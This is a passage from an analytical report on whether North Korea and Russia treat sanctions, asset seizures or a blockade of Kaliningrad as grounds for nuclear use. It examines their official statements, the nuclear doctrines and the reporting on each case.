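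Still, the condition would be hard to apply to sanctions. The law's official English text requires a situation that North Korea is compelled to meet with nuclear weapons alone. A nuclear strike wouldn't bring in fuel or food, and it would invite retaliation that would end the state much faster than any shortage. North Korea also came close to economic collapse in the 1990s, when a famine killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and the state survived without starting a war. The precedent is imperfect because North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear bomb.

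Kim's own words are the biggest obstacle to North Korea arguing later that sanctions are destroying it. In the speech to parliament presenting the law, he said the country would never give up its weapons even if it faced 100 years of sanctions, as Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* reported.

The condition becomes more plausible if economic collapse leads to unrest and the leadership expects foreign troops to take advantage. A loose precedent dates from March 2010, when a South Korean newspaper reported that the US military's Pacific command would lead talks among institutes from South Korea and neighboring countries on how to handle a crisis inside North Korea. An army spokesman replied that those who sought to bring down the system would fall victim to "unprecedented nuclear strikes", in the text that Hayes and Bruce reproduce. In 2006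 the ministry had described sanctions as an attempt to bring down the system. Together, the two statements would imply that sanctions could bring a nuclear strike, but North Korea did not connect them. Its law does not explicitly name economic strangling, as Kidwai's list for Pakistan did.

None of the later changes reported narrows or widens the five conditions. In September 2023 parliament wrote the nuclear policy into the constitution, and Kim said that no one was allowed to flout it, according to DW. Parliament revised the constitution again in March 2026, but the government did not publish the text until November. The revision dropped reunification with South Korea, redefined the national territory and strengthened Kim's authority over the nuclear forces (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). It also codified the country's status as a "responsible nuclear weapons state"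 and its rules for nuclear command (Han, 2026, *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*).

### The statements of autumn 2026

On September 16, 2026, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven countries including the United States, South Korea and Japan, published a report on North Korean laborers abroad. The eleven governments said in a joint statement that Resolutions 2375 and 2397 prohibit this work (reproduced in Mr. Sanctions, *September 16, 2026*, 2026). Five days later, North Korea's foreign ministry called the team a US-backed "ghost group" and its scrutiny unlawful interference (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). The ministry also said that no new sanctions could block the country's development (Reuters, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, 2026).

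In late October the eleven countries and the European Union issued another statement reaffirming the goal of denuclearization and urging all UN members to enforce the sanctions. On October 31 a ministry spokesman called the statement a "wanton violation" of North Korea's sovereignty. The spokesman also said, "Sanctions and pressure may work on the weak but never on us", according to Reuters' *North Korea says sanctions don't work to deny its status* (2026).

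The claims that sanctions are an act of war and that they don't work are more compatible than they seem, because sanctions can be hostile even if they fail. The spokesman's complaint in October was mainly about status, so it doesn't depend on whether any oil tanker turns back. In the fuller quotations in Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026), the spokesman accuses hostile forces of "denying the constitutional status of our state", meaning its status as a nuclear power.

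The label was milder than in 2017, when the ministry complained of both a violation of sovereignty and an act of war. The October spokesman mentioned nuclear weapons only to say that sanctions could not change North Korea's position as a nuclear state. Neither the speaker's rank nor the channel, KCNA, explains the softer tone, because both were the same as in 2006.

Over the next few weeks, North Korea published its revised constitution and Kim turned down Trump's offer of talks. Trump left Asia without meeting him. Euronews' *North Korea's leader highlights 'sovereignty' after rebuffing Trump offer for talks* (2026) reported that Kim was still stressing sovereignty. In 2006, by contrast, North Korean diplomats met Americans within two weeks of the "declaration of war".

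### Why the language softened

Trade with Russia is the most common explanation. North Korea has supplied shells, missiles and troops for Russia's war in Ukraine, and Russia has supplied oil. The MSMT's first report, in 2025, estimated that Russia had delivered more than a million barrels of refined products in 2024, at least twice the annual cap in Resolution 2397. This trade would make sanctions less worrying, which helps explain why Kim, who asked for sanctions relief in Hanoi, could turn down a meeting in 2026.

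But Russian trade can't explain the origin of the boast. The ministry was calling sanctions "unworkable" in 2006, when Russia was voting for them. Kim's remark about 100 years of sanctions also came before the large arms shipments to Russia. North Korea says in good years and bad that sanctions fail, so the boast is very weak evidence of whether they do.

The UN's panel of experts on the sanctions closed in April 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal, though the sanctions stayed in force. The MSMT took over the panel's monitoring work without a UN mandate, which explains the "ghost group" insult. The panel's closure may also explain the spokesman's jibe that the West lacks the means to prove its sanctions effective.

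Russia's veto probably matters more because it helped block new sanctions. North Korea's strongest language, in 2006 and 2017, answered sanctions that the Council had just passed unanimously. Russia and China vetoed the next major attempt in May 2022. In autumn 2026 the ministry was answering a report and a joint statement, which are much smaller provocations than losing nearly 90 percent of the country's refined oil. Some of the apparent change in North Korea's attitude may therefore reflect a change in what it was responding to.

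North Korea would prefer to attribute its softer language on sanctions to confidence in its arsenal. On September 28 Vice Foreign Minister Kim Son-gyong told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanent and described its deterrent as "absolute and irresistible", according to Yonhap's *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026). Han puts the arsenal at roughly 60 to 100 weapons, with enough new material for 7 to 18 more each year. But confidence didn't soften the foreign ministry's language in December 2017, when it called sanctions an act of war in the same statement in which it boasted that it could threaten the US mainland. The larger arsenal may instead explain why the ministry no longer promises more warheads in response to sanctions. Kim Jong Un has already ordered an "exponential" increase, so the promise would add nothing.

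The smaller provocation and the Russian oil together explain the autumn statements better than the arsenal does, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. A new Security Council resolution passed while Russian oil was still flowing would help separate their effects. If the ministry then used the phrase "act of war" again, its language would seem to depend more on Council votes than on shortages at home.

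## Russia: sanctions and the nuclear alert of February 2022

When North Korea linked sanctions to nuclear weapons, it mostly promised to build more of them. President Vladimir Putin went further on February 27, 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine. He complained about Western sanctions in one sentence and put Russia's nuclear forces on alert in the next. Putin's wording and what the forces then did weaken the case that the alert was a response to sanctions, though on its face it is the best example of a major nuclear power answering economic pressure with its armed forces.

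### The order of February 27

According to DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022), when Putin ordered the alert, Western governments had just agreed to cut some Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, and to freeze his personal assets. They were also sending weapons. The day before the order, Germany dropped its longstanding policy of not sending arms to active conflicts and promised Ukraine 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles.

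On television, Putin ordered Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, to move Russia's deterrence forces to a "special regime of combat duty". *Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert* (Bugos, 2022) quotes him as saying that Western countries "aren't only taking unfriendly economic actions" against Russia, "but leaders of major NATO countries are making aggressive statements" about it. His next sentence gave the order and began "So, I order". According to TASS's *Putin orders "special service regime" in Russia's deterrence force*, by economic actions he meant the "illegitimate sanctions" that everyone knew about. He did not single out a particular sanction or say what the West could do to end the alert.

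The phrase "special regime of combat duty" puzzled specialists. Konstantin Eggert, a former Russian officer who was DW's Russia analyst, said it did not exist in Russian military manuals, which recognize four levels of alert: regular, heightened, threat of war and full. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, first reported that Putin had ordered the highest level, but two days later corrected this to the second of the four in *Ukraine Conflict Update 12* (2022). When journalists asked the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, what the order meant, he said only that it was "absolutely clear", according to Interfax's *Putin's decision to put deterrence forces on high alert*.

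On February 28 Shoigu told Putin that the command centers of the strategic missile forces, the Northern and Pacific fleets and long-range aviation had begun working with extra staff, according to Mazurenko's *Nuclear weapons* (2022). PIR Center's *Special Mode Of Combat Duty* (2022) reports that on March 1 Northern Fleet submarines began exercises in the Barents Sea, and mobile launchers for Yars intercontinental missiles dispersed into forests in the Irkutsk region to practice hiding.

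The United States and its allies saw no major change in how Russia had deployed its nuclear forces, according to Good Authority's *Here's what high combat alert for Russia's nuclear forces means*. Pavel Podvig, who studies those forces at the UN's disarmament research institute, told Defense One that he had never heard an announcement like that of the alert before (*What Just Happened With Putin's Nuclear Forces?*, 2022). After Shoigu's report, Podvig judged the order less dramatic than some had suggested and aimed mainly at political effect, according to The Irish Times' *Putin puts world on alert with high-stakes nuclear posturing*. Russia did raise its alert, but only slightly, by putting more people on duty and holding some drills.

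### Were the sanctions the cause?

Observers disagreed from the start about Putin's reasons for the alert. *Ukraine conflict* (Fiorenza, Roque and Wasserbly) cited both the sanctions and the statements. *Nuclear rhetoric and escalation management in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Horovitz and Stolze, 2023), a chronology of more than 200 statements and actions with a nuclear dimension, also cited both. TASS, the Russian state news agency, opened its report by attributing the order to aggressive statements alone and treated the sanctions as a separate complaint.

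The grammar gives some support to TASS. Putin's sentence has the form "not only X but also Y", where X is the sanctions, and the order follows with "so" or, in the translation used by The Washington Times (2022), "therefore". If a man says that his neighbor not only plays loud music but has now threatened his dog, so he has called the police, most listeners would assume that he called because of the threat, even though the music is part of his complaint. The sanctions occupy the same position in Putin's sentence as the music does in this one. Still, "so" can refer to both X and Y, and Putin could have left the sanctions out if he thought they were irrelevant.

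Later explanations from Moscow all cite the statements. That evening the state television channel Rossiya 1 illustrated its report on the order with remarks by British foreign secretary Liz Truss, according to the BBC's *Ukraine conflict*. On Monday Peskov said the decision had followed, "in particular", Truss's talk of clashes between NATO and Russia. TASS's *Russia put nuclear forces on special alert after UK foreign secretary's statement* reported that Putin repeated this on March 5, saying Russia had to decide on the alert immediately after Truss "blurted" that NATO might get involved.

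The Kremlin's explanation is hard to take at face value. Truss had told Sky News that unless the West stopped Putin in Ukraine, other countries would come under threat and it could end in a conflict with NATO, but she added, "We do not want to go there." DW's *How serious are Putin's nuclear threats?* pointed out that neither Truss nor any other NATO representative had talked about attacking Russian troops. The explanation also suited the Kremlin, because saying that NATO was about to join the war made the alert look defensive. Attributing the alert to a banking ban would have made the government look reckless and shown that the ban hurt.

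There are better reasons than the Kremlin's word to doubt that sanctions were the main cause of the alert. On February 24, before the SWIFT decision, Putin had already threatened outsiders who interfered in Ukraine with consequences "such as you have never seen". The sanctions became much heavier after the alert, but Putin did not order another alert in response. When Russia announced in October 2022 that it had put forces on alert again, it cited an alleged Ukrainian plan to use a radioactive "dirty bomb".

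Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, concluded on March 8 that Putin was trying to deter Western support for Ukraine. She was probably right, since that motive fits both his threat of February 24 and the arms deliveries, which he did not mention in the order but had good reason to worry about. The sanctions may have made the Kremlin feel more besieged that weekend. The order doesn't settle Putin's motive, and it doesn't show that sanctions alone would have produced an alert.

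If the alert was meant to make the West drop its sanctions, it failed within a day. On February 28 Truss announced asset freezes on three more Russian banks, and the EU closed its airspace to Russian aircraft. If Putin wanted to keep NATO out of the war, the alert looks more successful, since NATO's foreign ministers rejected a no-fly zone over Ukraine on March 4. However, President Joe Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine even before the alert, so it is unclear how much difference it made. Horovitz and Stolze class the West's decision to limit itself to sanctions and military aid as de-escalatory. Western governments were using sanctions partly as a substitute for fighting, and Russia had an interest in their continuing to do so.

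### "Like a declaration of war"

On March 5, Putin visited an Aeroflot training center outside Moscow and took questions from female flight crew. When a co-pilot asked whether Russia would declare martial law, he said in his answer that the sanctions were "like a war", in the Kremlin's English version, *Meeting with female aircrew members of Russian airlines* (2022). Interfax's *Sanctions imposed on Russia are like declaration of war* (2022) gives the comparison as "like the declaration of war", and the BBC's *Putin says sanctions over Ukraine are like a declaration of war* gives it as "akin to a declaration of war".

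In all three versions, Putin went on to say that, thank God, it had not come to that. Most headlines omitted this. Unlike North Korea in 2006, Putin only made a comparison, and he partly withdrew it in the next sentence.

In the same answer, Putin said that Russia's "so-called partners" understood what "this" could lead to, and then brought up Truss and the nuclear alert. "This" might mean the sanctions or the whole confrontation, so a nervous listener could take the remark as a nuclear hint. But the only cause he gave for the alert was Truss's remark.

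In the rest of his answer, Putin said that Russian law provides for martial law in case of foreign aggression, and that this was "not the case now". The sanctions had been in force for a week, so he evidently did not count them as aggression. He was much blunter about a no-fly zone, saying Russia would regard any country that took part in one as a participant in the war "that very second".

Putin's practical response to the sanctions was economic. Interfax reported in *Putin convenes govt meeting to discuss sanctions imposed on Russia* that he called ministers together to discuss them on February 28, the day after the alert. At the Aeroflot center, he promised to adjust pensions and benefits and to free businesses from the threat of prosecution for some economic crimes.

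### Medvedev and the frozen assets

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who became deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, has used stronger language. In March 2022, after France's finance minister spoke of waging all-out economic war on Russia, Medvedev replied on Twitter that economic wars had quite often turned into real ones. He didn't mention nuclear weapons then, but Horovitz and Stolze record that in July he called it "absurd" to try to punish a country with a large nuclear arsenal. He was objecting to war-crimes tribunals, although one could easily stretch the argument to cover sanctions.

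Medvedev's most explicit warning about economic measures came on December 4, 2025. The European Commission had proposed the day before to use Russian state assets, frozen in Belgium since 2022, to back a "reparations loan" of €90 billion to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid compensation for the war. Medvedev's post appeared in several wordings:

- In English on X, Medvedev wrote that if the "crazy EU" stole the assets, Russia "may view it as a casus belli", meaning an act that justifies war, according to European Pravda's *Medvedev claims EU risks war by redirecting frozen Russian assets to Ukraine* (2025).
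- The translation in Reuters' *Russia's Medvedev says EU seizure of frozen assets could be tantamount to justification for war* (2025) has "tantamount to a casus belli", with consequences for Brussels and individual EU countries.
- LaPresse's *Ukraine Medvedev EU theft of Russian assets could be a casus belli* (2025) adds an appeal to international law and a threat to recover the money as reparations in kind from Russia's "defeated enemies".

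Each version is conditional ("may", "could"), and none mentions nuclear weapons. The legal claim is weak, because taking money from a securities depository isn't armed force, and neither "casus belli" nor "act of war" has standing in the UN Charter. An unnamed Russian official similarly told the news outlet Faridaily that approval of the loan would be "tantamount to a declaration of war". Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin ready to compromise on frozen assets* (2025) carried that quotation under a headline about Moscow's willingness to bargain over the same money.

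Medvedev threatened war over the use of the frozen assets, not over the freeze itself, which Russia had by then tolerated for nearly four years. The threat was therefore a deterrent, and the EU did back off. The plan to use them failed on December 19 after months of negotiation, according to aerospace analyst Aboulafia's *December 2025 Letter* (2025).

Medvedev deserves little of the credit. Belgium led the resistance to using Russian assets, and its stated fears were legal. Prime Minister Bart De Wever said that a Cold War investment treaty, under which Russia might sue, hung over his government like a "Sword of Damocles", according to IISD's *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets* (2026). Belgium stood to owe as much as a third of its annual GDP. De Wever might have cited the legal risk to avoid admitting a fear of war, but that risk was large enough to explain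 Belgium's position by itself.

### What the 2024 doctrine covers

Russia published a new nuclear doctrine on November 19, 2024. The official English text is the Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Much of the confusion about the doctrine comes from conflating two lists that serve different purposes.

Paragraph 15 lists ten "main military risks" that could grow into threats of aggression and that nuclear deterrence should neutralize. They include an adversary's missile defenses, the expansion of military alliances towards Russia's borders and large exercises nearby. Another item, the isolation of part of Russia's territory, is relevant to the 2026 threats over Kaliningrad. Listing a risk does not mean that Russia may respond to it with nuclear weapons. If it did, the conditions for nuclear use would have been met continuously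 since the 1940s, because the first item is a potential adversary's possession of nuclear weapons. As the doctrine defines it, deterrence is continuous in peacetime and, under paragraph 3, includes diplomatic, economic and information measures.

The conditions for use are in paragraphs 18 and 19. Paragraph 18 states the general right, and paragraph 19 sets out five situations that make nuclear use possible:

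1. Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking its territory or an ally's.
2. An adversary uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces or facilities abroad.
3. An adversary acts against critical state or military infrastructure in a way that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.
4. Aggression against Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
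5. Russia receives reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in a massive attack and crossed its border.

Neither list includes sanctions or the denial of technology. The document uses the word "economic" only to describe Russia's own policies. Paragraph 15 mentions technology in connection with weapons of mass destruction, but the concern there is that it will spread too freely, not that Russia will be denied it.

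An official complaining about sanctions would cite the sovereignty clause, number four above. It requires aggression with conventional weapons that critically threatens sovereignty or territory. An embargo involves no weapons, so it would not meet this condition even if it critically threatened a country's sovereignty. The previous doctrine, from 2020, required a threat to "the very existence of the state", but that clause also concerned an attack, as *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Kimball, 2024) notes. The revision lowered the level of threat required but kept the requirement of a conventional attack.

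The infrastructure clause is looser, because it names no weapon. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), an American translation, renders the key term as "a strike", but the Foreign Ministry's own English has "actions … affecting" the infrastructure, which could presumably include a cyberattack. Applying the clause to chip controls would be a stretch, even if they left Russia short of parts for its early-warning radars, because it concerns actions that disable something Russia already has, not limits on what it can buy. But a determined official could make that argument more easily from this clause than from the sovereignty clause.

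In *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use*, Grajewski (2024) argues that Russia's idea of sovereignty includes economic autonomy and the stability of the regime, and that the doctrine's vague wording lets Moscow present anything from military aid to economic sanctions as a potential trigger. She also doubts that Putin would consult the clauses before deciding. Both points seem right, since Russian officials can say that sanctions attack the country's sovereignty, and the president can order whatever he likes. But an official who wanted to call sanctions a trigger would have to ignore half of the sentence he was relying on. Horovitz and Stolze record that the Foreign Ministry itself said in November 2022 that the doctrine then in force did not permit an "expansive interpretation".

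When Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, it had been under very heavy sanctions for more than two and a half years. Its officials added new risks to paragraph 15, including attacks on environmentally hazardous sites, but chose not to add economic warfare. Putin justified the changes by pointing to NATO and to Western military support for Ukraine. Minic (2025) suggests in *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* that President Donald Trump's policy towards Russia could shorten the doctrine's life.

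### Chip controls and the rest of the record

The United States announced controls on chip exports to Russia on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Exporters now needed a license to send Russia semiconductors, computers, telecoms equipment and much else, and Washington would normally refuse it. The rules also covered many goods made abroad with American software or machinery, including chips from Taiwan and South Korea. The EU, Britain, Japan and others adopted similar limits.

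Some of these governments said openly that they wanted to weaken Russia's armed forces. On February 28, with the war under way, Truss announced that Britain, a nuclear-armed NATO member, would ban exports of high-end technology, which she said would "blunt Russia's military industrial capabilities", according to the BBC. Five days later Putin was still complaining about Truss, but about her remark on NATO rather than the export ban.

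Russia responded to the chip controls mainly by getting around them. It legalized "parallel imports", which are branded goods that traders bring in without the manufacturer's permission, and bought chips through middlemen in China, Hong Kong and Turkey. It retaliated economically against other measures. In spring 2022 it demanded that European customers pay for gas in rubles and cut off Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. When Western governments capped the price of Russian oil that December, Putin banned sales to buyers who applied the cap.

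Horovitz and Stolze's summary list contains 14 Russian statements or actions between February 2022 and March 2023 that they class as escalatory, meaning at least an implicit threat of nuclear use. The alert is one of them. None of the other 13 entries mentions sanctions or export controls. They concern matters such as outside intervention, Crimea, the four Ukrainian provinces that Russia annexed and the stationing of nuclear-capable missiles in Belarus.

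This restraint is less significant because the pressure on Russia was never complete. Russia kept importing chips, at higher prices, and kept earning money from oil and gas. Nobody knows how Moscow would have reacted to controls that stopped its missile factories.

Economic pressure can also affect nuclear policy more slowly. Before the new doctrine appeared, Minic argued that Russia might lower its nuclear threshold partly to make up for weaker conventional forces and a decline in its economic and technological potential. Sanctions and chip controls contribute to that kind of decline. A country that can't replace its precision missiles has more reason to rely on its nuclear ones, and it can make that shift without officials mentioning chips.

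## Russia: the threat of nuclear use over a blockade of Kaliningrad

In September 2026 Russia told NATO in writing that it was ready to use nuclear weapons if the alliance tried to cut off Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic Sea. Putin had left the reason for his 2022 alert unclear, but this time Russia stated its condition, which could fall well short of an invasion. Kidwai's list for Pakistan is just as explicit, but it survives only in two visitors' notes, whereas Russia sent NATO a text and NATO answered it.

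### How Kaliningrad gets its supplies

Kaliningrad lies between Poland and Lithuania, both members of NATO and the EU. It is slightly bigger than the US state of Connecticut, according to MarineLink's *Russia Threatens Nuclear Retaliation as Baltic Tensions Rise* (2026). Russia has its main Baltic naval base and nuclear-capable Iskander missiles there, according to ABC News' *Russia warns NATO of a possible nuclear response* (2026).

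Freight from the rest of Russia reaches Kaliningrad overland through Belarus and Lithuania, or by ship. Lithuania can close the land route without using force, because the trains cross its territory. Closing the sea route would take warships, mines or drones. Russian officials use the word "blockade" for closing either route.

In June 2022, Lithuania's railway stopped carrying Russian steel and other metals to Kaliningrad because EU sanctions on those goods had taken effect. Russian officials called this a blockade. The region's governor estimated that the sanctions would eventually affect up to half of what it imported from the rest of Russia. Lithuania's prime minister, Ingrida Šimonytė, denied that this was a blockade and said the metals made up only about 1 percent of the freight. Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, flew to Kaliningrad and promised a response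 that ordinary Lithuanians would feel.

The European Commission settled most of the dispute on July 13 with legal guidance that let Russia keep sending most sanctioned goods by rail, up to the average volume of the previous three years, but not by road. Russia has tolerated the remaining limits since then. Kaliningrad has come to rely more on ships, according to MarineLink's *Russia to Spend $576m on Kaliningrad Supply Ferries* (2026).

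### Paragraph 15(g)

Russia's nuclear doctrine had no clause on isolation in 2022. Russia added one, paragraph 15(g), in November 2024. In the Foreign Ministry's English text, the clause covers a potential adversary's actions aimed at isolating part of Russia's territory, "including blocking access to vital transport communications".

Specialists quickly connected the clause with Kaliningrad. Starchak (2024), in *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?*, wrote that the clause immediately brought the exclave to mind. Oleg Krivolapov, of a Russian Academy of Sciences institute that studies the United States, made the same connection in comments he, Trenin and colleagues gave to the Russian International Affairs Council. He thought the clause also reduced an adversary's options for escalating below the nuclear level. Without it, a NATO planner might see a blockade of Kaliningrad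 as a safe way to hurt Russia, because no soldier would have to cross the border.

But paragraph 15 lists risks, while paragraphs 18 and 19 set out the conditions for nuclear use. Pyotr Topychkanov, another of the Russian experts, said the listed dangers are not in themselves a reason to use nuclear weapons. His reading is useful because a Russian specialist has no obvious motive to make the doctrine look weaker than it is.

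### The note to NATO

European governments had been stopping ships linked to Russia well before the September warning. In January 2026, French forces in the western Mediterranean boarded the tanker *Grinch*, which had sailed from Murmansk. Such boardings target particular ships, usually over false flags or sanctions, and let other traffic pass, so they don't amount to a blockade. NATO countries had also held several exercises around the Baltic and planned more for October. The alliance had patrolled the area since 2025 to protect undersea cables and pipelines.

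In the last days of September, the Russian embassies in Britain, Ireland and Belgium claimed that NATO was preparing an air and naval blockade of Kaliningrad. The embassy in Ireland attributed this to unspecified "reports coming in", according to Meduza's *Russia threatens NATO with a nuclear strike* (2026). The embassy also said that Russia had no plans to escalate tensions with Europe. The embassies were responding to European politicians who had accused Russia of stepping up sabotage and drone attacks.

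Moscow sent NATO a similar warning in a diplomatic note, which Reuters saw and reported on September 30. In the passage quoted by MarineLink, which carried the Reuters report, Russia said it would be ready to use every means it had, "including nuclear weapons", to defend its territory if NATO countries undertook "any attempt aimed at isolating the Kaliningrad Region from the rest of the country". Moscow also warned that a conflict could involve Russian strikes on "decision-making centers" in NATO countries from the start.

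The words "aimed at isolating" also appear in paragraph 15(g) of the doctrine, so whoever drafted the note probably had the doctrine at hand. The note uses them to describe the condition for a threat of nuclear use, rather than a risk, as in the doctrine. This condition is also much broader than any in paragraphs 18 and 19, since "any attempt" need not involve weapons or succeed. Read literally, it could cover a Lithuanian decision to close the railway.

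The threat is less definite because "including" leaves Russia free to respond with conventional forces alone, and "will be ready to use" is weaker than "will use". Paragraph 21 of the doctrine allows the president to inform other states or international organizations that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons. The note resembles such a message, except that the readiness depends on an event that had not happened.

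NATO replied in writing that none of its exercises or activities threatened Russian territory, and urged Russia to stop its "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric". Its spokesperson, Allison Hart, said the alliance was not targeting Kaliningrad. However, ABC News reported that Western military officers have said bases in Kaliningrad would be likely first targets if Russia attacked a NATO member. That scenario assumes Russia starts the war, but a suspicious reader in Moscow might not be reassured.

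When reporters asked Peskov about the warnings, he cited "rampant statements" about Kaliningrad from Poland and other European countries. He said it was only natural for Russian diplomats to remind "hotheads in Europe" of Russia's policy documents on the matter. In the headline of *Песков* (2026), Российская газета, the Russian government's newspaper, reported him as saying that diplomats were reminding the EU of a nuclear response to a blockade, but his quoted words don't mention nuclear weapons. He was right that the doctrine deals with isolation, but "remind" is misleading because the doctrine does not promise a nuclear response to it.

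The note is a stronger nuclear signal than anything Russian officials said about sanctions in 2022, because it came through a formal channel and named both the nuclear weapons and the act that might lead to their use. It was also an attempt at deterrence, since NATO could comply by not blockading Kaliningrad. Its success is hard to measure, because if NATO never intended a blockade, we can't tell from the absence of one whether the threat worked.

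### October and November: claims and ferries

On October 12, Patrushev, by then an aide to Putin, claimed that "London and Brussels" were developing plans to blockade the whole Baltic Sea and the straits leading to it, and that Western countries were trying to organize interceptions of Russian ships. He was speaking in China to its transport minister, Liu Wei, according to *London, Brussels Working on Plans to Blockade Baltic Sea* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The blockade he alleged was much larger than the one in the embassy statements. Closing the straits would cut off St. Petersburg and Russia's Baltic oil ports as well as Kaliningrad, and China is a major buyer of Russian oil. Sputnik quoted no evidence from him and no mention of nuclear weapons.

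On November 21, drones hit and set fire to the *Sparta II*, a Russian ship with military links that had carried cargo to Kaliningrad. Finland's military said Ukraine was probably responsible. Kaliningrad's governor, Alexei Besprozvannykh, said the region's supplies were not under threat, according to Савенко (2026), in *Калининград заговорил о блокаде, что реально может нарушить снабжение области*.

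Two days later Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced that Russia would spend 47 billion rubles ($576 million), mainly from its rainy-day fund, on two giant rail ferries. They will carry freight between Baltiysk, on Kaliningrad's coast, and Ust-Luga, a port west of St. Petersburg. Mishustin complained that "attempts at a transport blockade" were making life harder for businesses in the exclave. Meduza's *Russia to spend 47 billion rubles on ferries to Kaliningrad* (2026) describes the ships as insurance against such a blockade.

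The ferries would help more if Lithuania restricted land transit than if NATO imposed a naval blockade. They will not enter service until 2030, and in a blockade they would be large, slow targets on a known route. A government that expected warships to close the sea within months would need stockpiles, escorts and air defenses much more urgently. Russia may have been working on those too. Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova said on December 3 that the region had all the supplies, including medicine, that it would need in a siege. But the ferries, the largest publicly announced expense, fit the slow economic problem that Kaliningrad has had since 2022.

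### The December campaign

On December 1 an anonymous user on the blogging site Medium posted a purported transcript of an October 16 phone call between French president Emmanuel Macron and British prime minister Andy Burnham. In it the two leaders talk of keeping Ukraine fighting until at least 2029, blocking Russia's access to the sea and making it lose Kaliningrad and Crimea. Russian state agencies and pro-government newspapers spread the story the following evening.

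The transcript is almost certainly a forgery. The Medium account that posted it had no other posts, and the text was in Japanese with an English translation, for no apparent reason. A South African outlet that had previously shared Russian propaganda covered the transcript before it appeared on Medium, according to the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2026). Sources close to the Kremlin told Meduza that political consultants working for Putin's administration had made it up. Meduza's *France and Britain say Russia’s fake transcript of a call* (2026) reported one theory that Moscow wanted to push Europe out of peace talks on Ukraine. In *A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain and France "vehemently" denied that the call took place. Peskov insisted that there was no doubt the transcript was authentic.

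On December 3 Russia's defence ministry made its own, more detailed claim that European countries had agreed with Ukraine in Kyiv in November to isolate Kaliningrad by the start of 2027, using aerial and naval drones that would pass as Ukrainian. According to Lenta.ru's *Планы Европы по блокаде Калининграда* (2026), the ministry also alleged that Britain and France were leading the effort and that London believed isolation would create the conditions for detaching the region from Russia. The ministry cited the drone attack of November 21 as evidence of hostile intent but did not publish the alleged plan.

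Moscow's account of who was behind the blockade changed from NATO in September to London and Brussels in October, and then to Britain and France, with Ukraine's help, in December. Real intelligence can change as new information comes in, but the December version blamed the countries that Moscow reportedly wanted to exclude from the peace talks and left out the United States, which was taking part in them.

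Russian officials and politicians also differed in how they brought in nuclear weapons:

- The defence ministry promised to act "decisively and adequately" with "all available forces and means" to protect shipping and territory. It did not use the word "nuclear".
- Peskov said that carrying out the alleged plans could lead to a catastrophe, according to Xinhua's *Russia warns against blockade of Kaliningrad region* (2026). He also accused Macron and Burnham of in effect planning a nuclear war with Russia.
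- Medvedev raised the possibility of a nuclear strike, while conceding that the transcript might be fake.
- Leonid Slutsky, a party leader in parliament, hinted at nuclear use if Europe started a conflict.
- Deputy Foreign Minister Dmitry Lyubinsky, speaking on December 4, promised only a "decisive response" to unfriendly steps, according to Lenta.ru's *В МИД России ответили на заявления Запада о Калининграде* (2026).

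The ministry, which would have to carry out any order, was more careful than the politicians. Its phrase "all available means" can include nuclear weapons, as can Pakistan's "complete spectrum", but the ministry chose not to repeat the blunter wording used in September.

Igor Korotchenko, who edits a Russian defence magazine, proposed giving some Iskander brigades nuclear warheads so that they could respond immediately to an attempted blockade. That would change Russia's forces, but Korotchenko is a commentator, and his proposal implies that those units did not already have warheads ready. The Baltic International Security Center, a research group, reached a similar view in a November report. According to Cole (2026), in *Fake Russia call between leaders of UK and France could fuel escalation*, the report argues that nuclear warheads in Kaliningrad have little operational use without launch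 systems and regular drills. Russia could still defend Kaliningrad with nuclear weapons based elsewhere.

### Would a blockade activate the doctrine?

Konstantin Kosachev, deputy speaker of Russia's upper house of parliament, made the most specific legal claim. On December 3 he told the state news service Vesti that European action to blockade Kaliningrad and Crimea would "directly" engage the doctrine on nuclear use. He argued that such action would be an attack on Russia's territorial integrity and would threaten the state's existence within its constitutional borders. *Косачев напомнил о ядерной доктрине РФ из-за возможной блокады Калининграда* (Карпенко, 2026) reports the interview. Kosachev introduced the claim with "from my point of view" and left Russia's actual response to military planners.

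Paragraph 15(g) only lists a risk, so Kosachev's argument has to rest on the sovereignty clause, which requires conventional aggression that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. How close a blockade comes to meeting that requirement depends on what the blockading states do.

| What happens | Is it aggression? | Does it involve conventional weapons? | Does it critically threaten territorial integrity? |
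|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania closes its railway and roads to Russian freight | Hard to argue, since it acts only on its own territory | No | No, while ships still arrive |
| Warships turn Russian ships back without firing | Yes, under the UN's definition | Arguable | Hard to show while supplies last |
| A NATO state's forces sink supply ships | Yes | Yes | More plausible as shortages grow |
| NATO forces besiege the region and try to seize it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

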